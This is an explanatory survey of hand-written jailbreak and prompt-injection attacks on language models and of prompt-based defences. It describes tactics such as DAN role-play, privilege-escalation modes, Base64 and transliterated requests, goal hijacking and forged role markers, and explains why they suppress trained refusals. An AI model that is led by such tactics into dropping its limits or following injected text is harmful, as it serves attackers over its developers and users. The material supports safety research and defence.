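# Hand-written attack prompts against large language models, and why they are brittle

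## Language models, their built-in limits and the prompts that reach them

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. It has learned from an enormous body of writing which pieces tend to follow which. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. Their developers also train them to decline some requests and add filters around them. Users soon found that a declined request would sometimes go through if they phrased it differently. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its limits forbid. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, largely by trial and error, and researchers later built programs to search for them. Hand-written jailbreaks are reputed to be brittle, meaning that a small change in the request, the model, the filter or the wording is enough to make them fail. Whether they deserve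 that reputation depends partly on how text reaches a model.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. Given the numbers so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

Here x₁ to xₜ, after the bar, are the tokens already in the sequence. The software picks the next token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Any token in the sequence, whoever typed it, can raise or lower the odds of a given continuation.

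Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, describes a chat as "just a sequence of tokens". Software joins the messages into one string and inserts special tokens to mark whose turn is whose. During training, each model learns which markers to expect. Two models built on the same base can use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the other's. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

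OpenAI (2025) documented one such format, Harmony, for its gpt-oss models. In its example, a system message sets the date and how much reasoning the model should do. Next comes the developer message, which holds the developer's instructions and is what most people call the system prompt. It contains an instruction to respond in riddles and a description of a weather-lookup tool. The user then asks about the weather in Tokyo, the model writes a line of reasoning and a request to the tool, and the tool returns 20 degrees and sunny. All of this goes back into the model as a single sequence of tokens, with token number 200006 marking the start of each message. Retrieved documents join the same sequence. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "prompt" for the entire text a model receives, including hidden instructions.

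Harmony also ranks instructions by source, with system text first, followed by the developer's text, the user's text and tool output. The models apply this ranking when instructions conflict because they were trained to, but nothing in the next-token calculation enforces it. Language models lack the strict separation between commands and data that, in a properly built database query, prevents anything a visitor types into a web form from running as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, drew this contrast in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

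Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside the models for the boundary between roles. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity to identify which role markers enclosed a passage of neutral web text, then ran them on a short conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in the user's markers. The style of the text affected the classification more than the markers did. These figures come from one conversation with one model, though tests on several other models gave similar results.

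### The layers of limits

Refusal training is the deepest built-in limit because it changes the model itself. After general training on text, the developer trains the model further until it declines certain kinds of request. A refusal is then a continuation that training has made likely, and the model computes it the same way as any other reply. Refusal training has been getting stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for the company's Astra model on a set of tests that use jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

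Developers can also set limits in the system prompt, which they write in ordinary language and can change without retraining the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the models handled harmful requests on the company's chat site, in both single exchanges and longer conversations.

A classifier is a separate model that checks a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful. Developers train it on examples and update it as new attacks turn up. OpenAI checks all text and images sent to its image generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The conversation can continue after a block. At the launch described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company had a less capable model answer the queries that its safeguards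 caught. It tuned the safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

The last layer is account monitoring, which can examine records after the model has replied. OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, and now considers more context when monitoring those users. Anthropic also lists offline monitoring among its layers, along with access controls that determine who may use which version of a model.

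A prompt acts directly on refusal training and the system prompt, because both work through the next-token calculation, which the attacker's words also influence. An input classifier inspects the prompt itself, so rewording the prompt may change the result. An output classifier reads the reply, so a prompt can influence it only by changing what the reply looks like. Account monitoring is mostly unaffected by prompts, since they cannot erase the log of earlier attempts or turn an ordinary account into a vetted one.

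### Ability and permission

All these layers restrict what a model will do, not what it can do. As *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "The model can perform certain tasks but will not." The paper compares jailbreaking to privilege escalation, which in computer security means gaining rights on a computer that its owner meant to withhold.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can use Mythos, which has some of those safeguards relaxed. If Mythos answers a virology question that Fable blocks, the only difference is in what each is permitted to answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for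 the versions that followed in November.

Rewording a prompt cannot remove limits on a model's ability. The 5.1 models output only text, and their training data ends in June 2026, so no rewording will get them to produce a photograph or recall something that happened that July. Jailbreaking a model does not supply information it lacks, though the model may well make up an answer.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

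Suppose a developer builds a translation tool whose system prompt tells the model to translate any text that follows into French. A user pastes in a letter from a stranger, one line of which asks the reader to forget about translating and just say "hello", and the tool prints "hello". This is a prompt injection, in which text placed in the model's input makes it follow someone other than the developer or the user. It isn't a jailbreak, because the model has no built-in limit against saying hello. A user who rewords a forbidden question until a plain chatbot answers it has jailbroken the model without using prompt injection.

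The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has tried to keep it distinct from jailbreaking, notably in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). Under his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt from its developer.

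Prompt injection and jailbreaking often occur together. As Brodt and colleagues describe it, injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input. That is enough if the text asks for something the model would do anyway, but if the model would refuse, the text must also contain a jailbreak. The categories can also overlap when the user is the attacker. When a user tells the model to disregard the system prompt, Brodt and colleagues call it direct prompt injection, and the same message is also a jailbreak if the system prompt forbade the result. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only when the user's message imitates a more trusted source, such as the system prompt. According to the security company Pillar Security, the 2025 list of risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt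 injection. A published figure for "prompt injection" may therefore cover either.

### Measuring an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = forbidden requests answered under the attack ÷ forbidden requests tried

Suppose a tester has 50 forbidden requests. The model answers 2 of them (4%) when they are typed plainly. When the tester wraps an attack prompt around each request, the model answers 30, so the attack success rate is 60%. The developer then updates the model, and when the tester runs the same 50 wrapped requests again, it answers only 5 (10%). People call an attack brittle when its success rate drops like this.

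The success rate depends on what counts as an answer and how many attempts are allowed. A crude check for stock refusal phrases will count a reply as a success even if it hedges and gives nothing away. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECHO* that a measure of mere compliance can give the same score to a cautious hedge and a fully usable harmful answer. If a single try works with probability p, and tries are independent, then at least one of k tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 10% and k = 10, that is 65%. Wu and colleagues' automated attack scored 66% on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, when they counted one prompt per request, and 80% when they counted the best of 25.

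An attack's success rate also depends on the model. Wu and colleagues ran two hand-written attacks from earlier research on the same 520 requests. DeepInception succeeded on 48% of the requests against Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.19% (one request) against Gemma-3-12B. The other attack, FlipAttack, succeeded on 65% of the requests against Gemma, a higher rate than against any of the other four models tested, so Gemma was not simply harder to attack.

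An attacker with black-box access can only send text to the model and read its replies. With white-box access, the attacker can also see the model's weights, so a program can calculate how a small change in the prompt would shift the probabilities of the reply, and improve the prompt step by step. Someone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing, and then needs no special prompt. Many commercial models offer only black-box access, although Xia and colleagues note that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones too. Writing an attack by hand requires only black-box access, so anyone with an account can try.

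### Wording, template and tactic

"The same attack" can mean the same tactic, the same template or the same wording. For example, a user might want to talk about football with a cooking assistant whose system prompt restricts it to food. The tactic is the general idea behind the attack, which might be to pass the question off as a cooking question. The template is a reusable paragraph that applies this idea by setting up a kitchen scene and leaving a blank for the off-topic question. The wording is the exact text the user sends, with the blank filled in.

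Most research on hand-written attacks is about templates. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) defines a fixed template as constant text with a predetermined slot, so only the request in the slot changes between uses. This is convenient for testing, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that a program that inserts a request into the slot may produce an ungrammatical sentence, and the model may then misunderstand the request. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) separates the way an attack packages a request from the way the attacker searches for candidate prompts. With a hand-written template, a person does the search manually, and the packaging stays fixed once the template is written.

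The levels matter when someone reports that an attack has stopped working, because a filter that matches exact text stops only one wording. It may miss the same template with a different request in the slot, and it will not stop a new template built on the same tactic. Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests to a given model, while a narrow one unlocks one specific behaviour.

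### The claim that hand-written attacks are brittle

In their review of earlier work, Wu and colleagues write that hand-crafted attacks apply a fixed transformation or prompt pattern "with no adaptive generation loop", so human creativity limits their variety and a developer can patch them once someone has identified them. *MasterKey* (2023) had already reported similar problems. It found only 85 jailbreak prompts, many of which no longer worked on newer versions of the chatbots. It sought to build a program that would write more, and noted that the complexity of language made it hard to define fixed patterns for doing so.

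That is three claims, and some could be true without the others. A rigid template might still do damage for months because nobody has reported it. Specialists disagree about blocking. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* suggests that rules could detect hand-written prompts, whereas David C warns against lists of known bad phrases because an attack can be rephrased in endless ways. Brodt and colleagues hold that any particular jailbreak loses its effect as vendors update their models and filters, while the underlying weakness persists. Whether a program can vary an attack depends on the program, and language models have become much better at writing since 2023.

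There are three questions to answer about hand-written attack prompts. Are they rigid, meaning their success rate falls sharply when the request or the model changes? Can developers easily block them, including reworded versions, without also blocking many harmless requests? Is it hard for a program to turn one working prompt into many?

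## Why rewording a request can get past a trained refusal

All three questions depend on why rewording works. People had been steering language models by wording alone for about two years before anyone jailbroke ChatGPT, and the attacks grew out of that practice.

### From setting tasks to overriding them

Getting a language model to do a new task used to mean retraining it on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on dozens of tasks without changing its weights. Each prompt described a task, sometimes with worked examples, and the model continued the text. On a test of conversational question answering, GPT-3 scored 81.5 out of 100 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. It could also unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic. Larger models generally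 gained more from examples in the prompt than smaller ones.

Programmers could now build a product by writing a prompt with a gap for the user's text, but that text could also give the model instructions. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and filled the gap with an instruction to ignore the developer's instructions and print something else. They called this goal hijacking, and it worked 58.6% of the time on text-davinci-002, the newest GPT-3 model they tested. Prompt leaking, in which the attacker gets the model to reveal the developer's prompt, worked 23.6% of the time.

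These attacks were prompt injections, and most needed no jailbreak because GPT-3 had little refusal training to overcome. Their success also depended on wording and layout. Changing the layout alone moved the hijacking rate from 43.6% to 58.6%, and success rates for the three prompt-leaking phrasings ranged from 2.9% to 23.6%. Attacks on the weakest model, text-ada-001, succeeded only 13.8% of the time. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) suggests that weaker models were less vulnerable because they were worse at following instructions, including the attacker's.

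ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did have refusal training, and its users set about getting round it. Neowin, citing CNBC, dates the best-known attempt to that December, when Reddit users wrote a prompt asking ChatGPT to play another chatbot called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", which would give the answers ChatGPT withheld. Other users tried personas with names such as PACO and Based, according to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student, set up a website called Jailbreak Chat where visitors could post prompts and vote on them. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reported that one of the site's role-play prompts, which had worked on the original ChatGPT, worked only occasionally on the new GPT-4. (Shen and colleagues eventually gathered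 1,405 jailbreak prompts for *Do Anything Now* (2023).)

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts from Albert's site into three types, with some prompts belonging to more than one. Pretending, used in 97% of the prompts, changes the setting of the conversation but still plainly asks the forbidden question. Privilege escalation, used in 18%, claims a special mode in which the rules don't apply. Attention shifting, used in 6%, gives the model a different job, such as translating a text or predicting a program's output, which produces the forbidden answer as a by-product. Liu and colleagues thought pretending was so common because it is easy. Anyone can invent a character without knowing the second language that a translation attack requires.

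The researchers then tried 40 forbidden questions with all 78 prompts, five times each on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries. The reported success rates are slightly overstated, because the models would answer questions on two of the eight topics, political campaigning and government decisions, without any jailbreak. Excluding those two topics, the paper's counts give success rates of 83% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66% for GPT-4. The ranking of prompt patterns is even less reliable, because the most successful pattern, simulating a jailbroken model, seems to have included only two prompts. It succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with an average of 87.4% for the 70 role-play prompts.

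Liu and colleagues also compared successive versions of DAN. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, while version 9.0, written in early March 2023, succeeded in all 200. They attributed the difference to OpenAI, which had begun to ban the older versions. The same tactic still worked when it was reworded.

Sorting prompts by how they look does not explain why any of them work. A later catalogue, *SoK* (2026), splits Liu's attention-shifting prompts across several of its own categories because they have little in common beyond changing the model's task.

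### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, looked for the reason in the way developers train models, and proposed two causes.

One proposed explanation is competing objectives. A model learns to refuse some requests, but it also learns to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions, and a prompt can set these against refusal. Suppose the user asks for a reply that opens with an enthusiastic phrase. The model complies because the instruction is harmless on its own and training has discouraged it from refusing harmless instructions. In ordinary writing, a refusal seldom follows an enthusiastic opening, so the model's next-token probabilities then favour continuing with an answer.

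Training builds this conflict in. Wei and colleagues point to the objective OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of GPT-4. Roughly, training pushed the model to maximise

reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

The reward reflects human preferences, including a preference for refusing harmful requests. The constants β and γ set how much the other two terms count. A safe reply can earn a high reward and still score lower overall than another reply if it is a very unlikely continuation of the text. Training a bigger model on the same objective involves the same trade-off, so Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not remove it.

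The other cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model's general training covers a vast range of text, while its refusal training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary prose. For example, large models learn from the web to follow instructions written in Base64, a scheme for writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but their refusal training probably contained few if any harmful requests in Base64. A model may therefore follow a harmful request in Base64 that it would refuse in ordinary prose. Scale can make this worse, since refusal training may not cover each new skill a larger model gains.

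To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They started with 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-team material, which safety training should have covered. They labeled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table shows the share of on-topic answers for some of the methods.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
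|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Reply must open enthusiastically | 22% | 0% |
| Reply must open with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against typical refusal language | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Most successful role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 75% | 0% |
| Largest combination of tactics | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

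The neutral greeting and the reversed rules are controls. If any extra instruction were enough to confuse the model, both should have worked about as well as the real attacks, and they did not. The evidence from the greeting is thin, because with 32 requests, 22% against 6% is only seven answers against two. The reversed rules are stronger evidence, since answers fell from eight to none.

Some of the best evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Wei and colleagues sent it requests in Base64, 91% of its replies were unclear and only 3% were on-topic answers, because it couldn't read the encoding properly. GPT-4 could read it and answered a third of the requests, so its greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more vulnerable to a role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat, which scored 97% on it and 75% on GPT-4.

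Combinations of attacks did best, and they stayed effective on a second set of 317 requests that Wei and colleagues had not looked at while designing the attacks. The largest combination got answers to 93% of these requests from GPT-4 and 87% from Claude. The perfect score in the table's last row deserves less weight because the attacker had 28 different tries at each request. Wei and colleagues also checked only whether the answers were on topic, not whether they were accurate or useful.

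A role-play prompt called Evil Confidant got no answers from GPT-4 when sent as a user message, but when Wei and colleagues put it in the system prompt, GPT-4 answered 53% of the requests. Ordinary chatbot users can't edit the system prompt, but the result fits the idea of competing objectives, because training leads the model to give more weight to a developer's instructions.

Wei and colleagues had no access to these models' weights or training data, so they could only infer the causes from the models' replies. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) nevertheless still uses their two categories to classify attacks.

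### The main tactics

Role-play gives the model a character who would not refuse, so staying in character conflicts with declining the request. Role-play attacks therefore work mostly through competing objectives.

Fictional framing puts the request inside a story or other creative writing. It can work through both causes, since the model has a legitimate-looking writing task to complete and the style may be unlike anything in its refusal training. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes the success of harmful requests in verse mainly to mismatched generalisation, and that of requests hidden in tales to a mixture of the two causes, though it says both probably operate in each.

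Some users claim a special status or a respectable purpose, such as research, that would make the request acceptable. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes appeals to education and research as competing objectives, because they strengthen the model's tendency to be helpful. The model usually cannot check the claim.

An attacker using an unusual encoding rewrites the request in a cipher, a different script or a rare language. This is the clearest example of mismatched generalisation, and it works only if the model can decode the text.

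Gradual escalation begins with innocuous questions and approaches the forbidden one over several turns. It probably works largely because of competing objectives, since each new answer is a natural continuation of the last. Refusal training that concentrated on single messages would also leave these longer exchanges poorly covered. Wei and colleagues did not test gradual escalation, and left attacks over several rounds as an open question.

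### How models represent refusal

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine what Wei and colleagues had to infer. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, looked for a pattern in them that corresponds to refusing:

refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

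Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them after one component was removed from their activations. Adding the component made the models refuse harmless requests. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that the method worked on 13 open-weight chat models. This suggests that a prompt could defeat refusal without affecting the model's other abilities, just by keeping that component low.

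Refusal involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), by Wollschläger and colleagues, found regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model will refuse it. This second finding is probably more useful for understanding jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

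Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harmfulness and refusal directions under three successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, and saw similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B. An ordinary harmful request raises both signals and a harmless one raises neither. With a DAN prompt, the harmfulness signal stayed high but the refusal signal dropped, as competing objectives would predict if the model detects the harm but something else outweighs the refusal. With CodeAttack, which disguises a request as computer code, both signals were low, much as they are for a harmless prompt, and this fits mismatched generalisation.

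The remaining attack, PAIR, in which a program keeps rewording the request, does not fit the theory well. It lowered the harmfulness signal and succeeded even though the refusal signal was active. Neither cause predicts that combination, which is also hard to reconcile with the general statement in *HARC* that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model reads the prompt.

Chua and colleagues then looked at the first 32 tokens of the replies. Once the model had begun to write the harmful answer, both signals came back, strongly under DAN and PAIR and more weakly under CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues argue that this was too late, because the model tended to continue a reply it had already begun. Wei and colleagues had given the same reason for the effect of an enthusiastic opening.

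If jailbreaks work by separating the two signals, tying them together should make models harder to jailbreak. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful requests raised both signals during the prompt and the reply. The average success rate of four attacks fell by a factor of about 4.7 on each model, and the models refused no more harmless requests than before. But the training also included ordinary practice at refusing harmful requests, which could account for part of the gain, so the experiment is not a clean test of the theory.

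### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and some developers train them to consult safety rules in that reasoning. In principle, this should help with both causes, because a model could identify a role-play scene as a pretext, or decode a strange-looking request and then recognise what the user is asking for.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether the reasoning does this in four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The classifier was right 76% to 88% of the time, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The token itself was of little use for the prediction. The information was in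 the activations, and it appeared mostly as the model reached the end of the prompt.

That alone doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect, because many requests are easy and an early decision can be correct. So Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning short at various points and had the model finish its answer several times from each one. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. They also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same most common outcome either way, and no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B refused more requests of both kinds, while the other three models tended to answer more of both.

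Sentences in which a model seemed to weigh whether to answer usually did not affect the outcome. In about 74% of the cases where its reasoning shifted from refusing towards answering, or the reverse, the outcome was already nearly certain.

The wording of the prompt therefore still largely determines whether these models refuse, as it did in 2023. But all four are small compared with the leading commercial systems, and a developer with more computing power might train a model whose reasoning does change its decisions. Ri and colleagues also examined several published methods meant to encourage that kind of reasoning. When the methods had much effect, they mostly made the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

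### Which cause has been reduced

Developers have made the most progress against competing objectives, at least in their familiar forms. Claude v1.3 refused every request that used a role-play prompt, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role-play. The training was not selective, as Wei and colleagues found that Claude also refused a harmless question in the same kind of prompt. Nor did it reduce Claude's weakness to Base64. Astra's higher refusal rate on OpenAI's cyberattack tests also suggests progress, but it doesn't show which of the two causes developers have reduced. The underlying conflict persists, since a DAN prompt could still suppress the refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B, a model released more than a year after DAN.

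Mismatched generalisation is harder to fix through training because a developer would have to anticipate every form a request could take. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* argues that a model may resist several techniques individually but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination falls outside its training. The paper reports compound attacks that support this.

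In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) gave ten open models the same 200 harmful requests in standard written Arabic, Hindi and English, and in a nonstandard spelling of each: Arabizi (informal Arabic in Latin letters), ITRANS (a Latin transliteration of Hindi) and Leetspeak (English with some letters swapped for digits). In the nonstandard spellings, average refusal rates fell from 93% to 25% for Arabic, from 93% to 32% for Hindi and from 98% to 48% for English.

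Unfamiliar spelling can fail to trigger a model's refusal training even when the model can read the request. Bin Safi tested comprehension by showing models a rewritten request with four similar meanings to choose from, and took the choice from the models' probabilities so that they could not refuse. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabizi requests, but it refused only 5% of them when they were given as ordinary prompts, compared with 94% in Arabic script. When Bin Safi told the models to decode each request first and then answer their own decoding, refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script.

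Yet more than half of the replies to rewritten requests were off topic, and only 1% of all 12,000 replies contained specific, usable harmful content. That share was at most 4.5% for any one model and rewritten script. Counting every reply without a refusal as a success would have made the attack look much more effective than it was. The models were also fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and larger models may not go off topic as often, given GPT-4's record with Base64.

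## Prompts used as a defence

Developers, like attackers, can exploit a model's sensitivity to wording. They can add a defensive prompt, which is text meant to make the model more likely to refuse. This requires no access to the model's weights, so a company that only rents a model can do it.

### Rules in the system prompt

The simplest defence is a rule in the system prompt, which stays the same for every conversation. A typical rule tells the model that it is a responsible assistant and must refuse harmful, illegal or unethical requests. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses this rule as a baseline. The rule should help most against attacks that work through competing objectives, because the attacker's instruction to comply now conflicts with an instruction to refuse.

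The wording of the rule matters a good deal. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) gave 32 model configurations a rule in the system prompt, then had a user ask for something that broke it. Most of the rules were harmless, such as a ban on a particular word, so the test mainly measured obedience to the developer rather than refusal training. When the system prompt stated the rule plainly, the models kept it 78.3% of the time on average. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%.

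A still stricter version, which also dictated the refusal the model should give, scored only 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. To pass, a model now had to give the prescribed refusal as well as keep the original rule, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that models broke that rule more often.

A system prompt can also tell the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict. Researchers call this goal prioritisation.

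### Reminders around the user's text

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put the user's message between two sentences. The first tells ChatGPT to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content, and the second repeats the point. The idea comes from psychology, where reminders help people stick to an intention. Xie and colleagues had noticed that many jailbreaks put ChatGPT into a special "mode", and reasoned that the surrounding text could set a responsible mode first.

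Xie and colleagues tested the reminder against 58 prompts from the Jailbreak Chat website, each combined with 10 harmful instructions. All 58 had worked more than 20% of the time on undefended ChatGPT. The reminder cut the attacks' average success rate from 67.2% to 19.3% on ChatGPT, from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4 and from 14.2% to 5.0% on Llama-2. On Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, the rate fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. Their explanation is that a reminder works only if training has given the model values to be reminded of.

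The wrapper's opening and closing sentences worked better together than either did alone, and the opening sentence helped more than the closing one. A praising tone worked slightly better than a warning. The reminder was much less effective against a multi-step attack that included a fake reply in which ChatGPT had already agreed to the jailbreak. Attempts to extract one group of email addresses this way still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 93% without the reminder.

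The reminder seemed to do little harm to ChatGPT's ordinary performance, since its scores on twelve language tasks mostly stayed about the same. The largest drop, about four points, was on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the reminder seems to have made ChatGPT choose "neutral" too often. But none of these tasks used harmless requests that sound harmful, which are the ones a more cautious model is most likely to refuse.

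Later tests were less favourable. In *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), a self-reminder on GPT-3.5 cut the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%, but it helped less against requests that a program had reworded in plain language. The paper attributes this difference to the conspicuous set-ups in hand-written jailbreaks, which the reminder can counteract and plain rewordings lack. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) tested the reminder on diffusion language models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The paper's attack still succeeded about 70% of the time on one set of requests, and the reminder raised its success rate on another.

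### Examples of refusals

A developer can also use in-context defence (ICD), which shows the model a refusal by inserting an invented exchange before the real conversation. *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024) reproduces an example in which a user asks for a harmful script, insisting that it is educational, hypothetical and fictional, and the model declines. The exchange has the same markers as a real one, so the model processes it like any earlier turn. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and ICD uses the same ability to teach refusal.

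Examples can also work against the developer. *PrimeGuard* (2024) notes that a few doctored examples can make a model either more or less susceptible to jailbreaks, so attackers can use them too. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that even well-meant examples can clash with the rest of a defensive prompt. Qwen-7B-Chat responded safely to 94.6% of harmful requests when the safety prompt gave it a role, and to 95.2% when general examples were added. When the safety prompt described a task instead, adding general examples lowered the safe share from 96.5% to 75.3%. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode got worse with every combination of examples and safety prompt, by 5 to 16 points.

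### Marking off untrusted text

In a prompt injection, the hostile text often arrives in a web page or email that the model reads while working for an innocent user. A developer can put labels or boundary marks around the page or email and tell the model to treat everything inside as material to work on, never as instructions. Language models lack a separation between commands and data, and this prompt imitates one in words.

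The imitation is imperfect. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI used an instruction of this kind to generate training examples, but had to discard the cases where the injected text still took control.

McCauley and colleagues measured the effect of the warning by planting instructions in the text that tools returned to a model, such as emails, web pages and product descriptions. With no warning in the system prompt, the models resisted the planted instruction 63.4% of the time on average. A brief warning that tool output was untrusted raised this to 69.3%, and a detailed one to 76.2%. The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31%, but with the detailed warning Grok reached 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%.

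Attackers can also forge the boundary. When the planted text was formatted to seem outside the surrounding data, average resistance fell from 75.4% to 69.6%. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that forge the role markers themselves, so that tool output looks like a message from someone more trusted.

Models that resisted a planted instruction usually still did what the user asked. McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 responses that had passed the test and found that 79% completed the user's task fully and another 17% did so substantially.

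### Defensive prompts found by search

A developer can use a program to search for good wording. Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write five reminders and added their own. GPT-4, in two roles called "Reasoner" and "Refiner", then revised the candidates over several rounds, using the results of 370 separate attacks as feedback. The final version did best. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) gives a model two similar jailbreaks, one that failed and one that worked, and asks it what made the difference. The model then proposes a new rule, which goes directly into the system prompt.

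Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) searches for a defensive suffix token by token, using the model's weights to calculate which changes would make a safe reply more likely. The developer then attaches the suffix to every input. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that RPO greatly reduces attack success with little effect on harmless requests, and that the suffix also works on models whose weights the developer can't see. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) still uses RPO and the 2023 self-reminder as baselines for newer defences. All these searches are limited because they favour wording that works on known attacks, which later attacks may not resemble.

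### A second model as judge

The defences so far try to influence the model that answers. A developer can instead prompt a second model, or another copy of the same one, to judge the request. This judge relies on its prompt, whereas a classifier is trained on examples. The judge doesn't have to carry out the request, and an attack has to get past both the judge and the model that answers. *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (2024) proposed such a judge, SelfDefend, and described it as "generic enough to defend against all existing jailbreak attacks". The paper based this claim on a manual analysis of various jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

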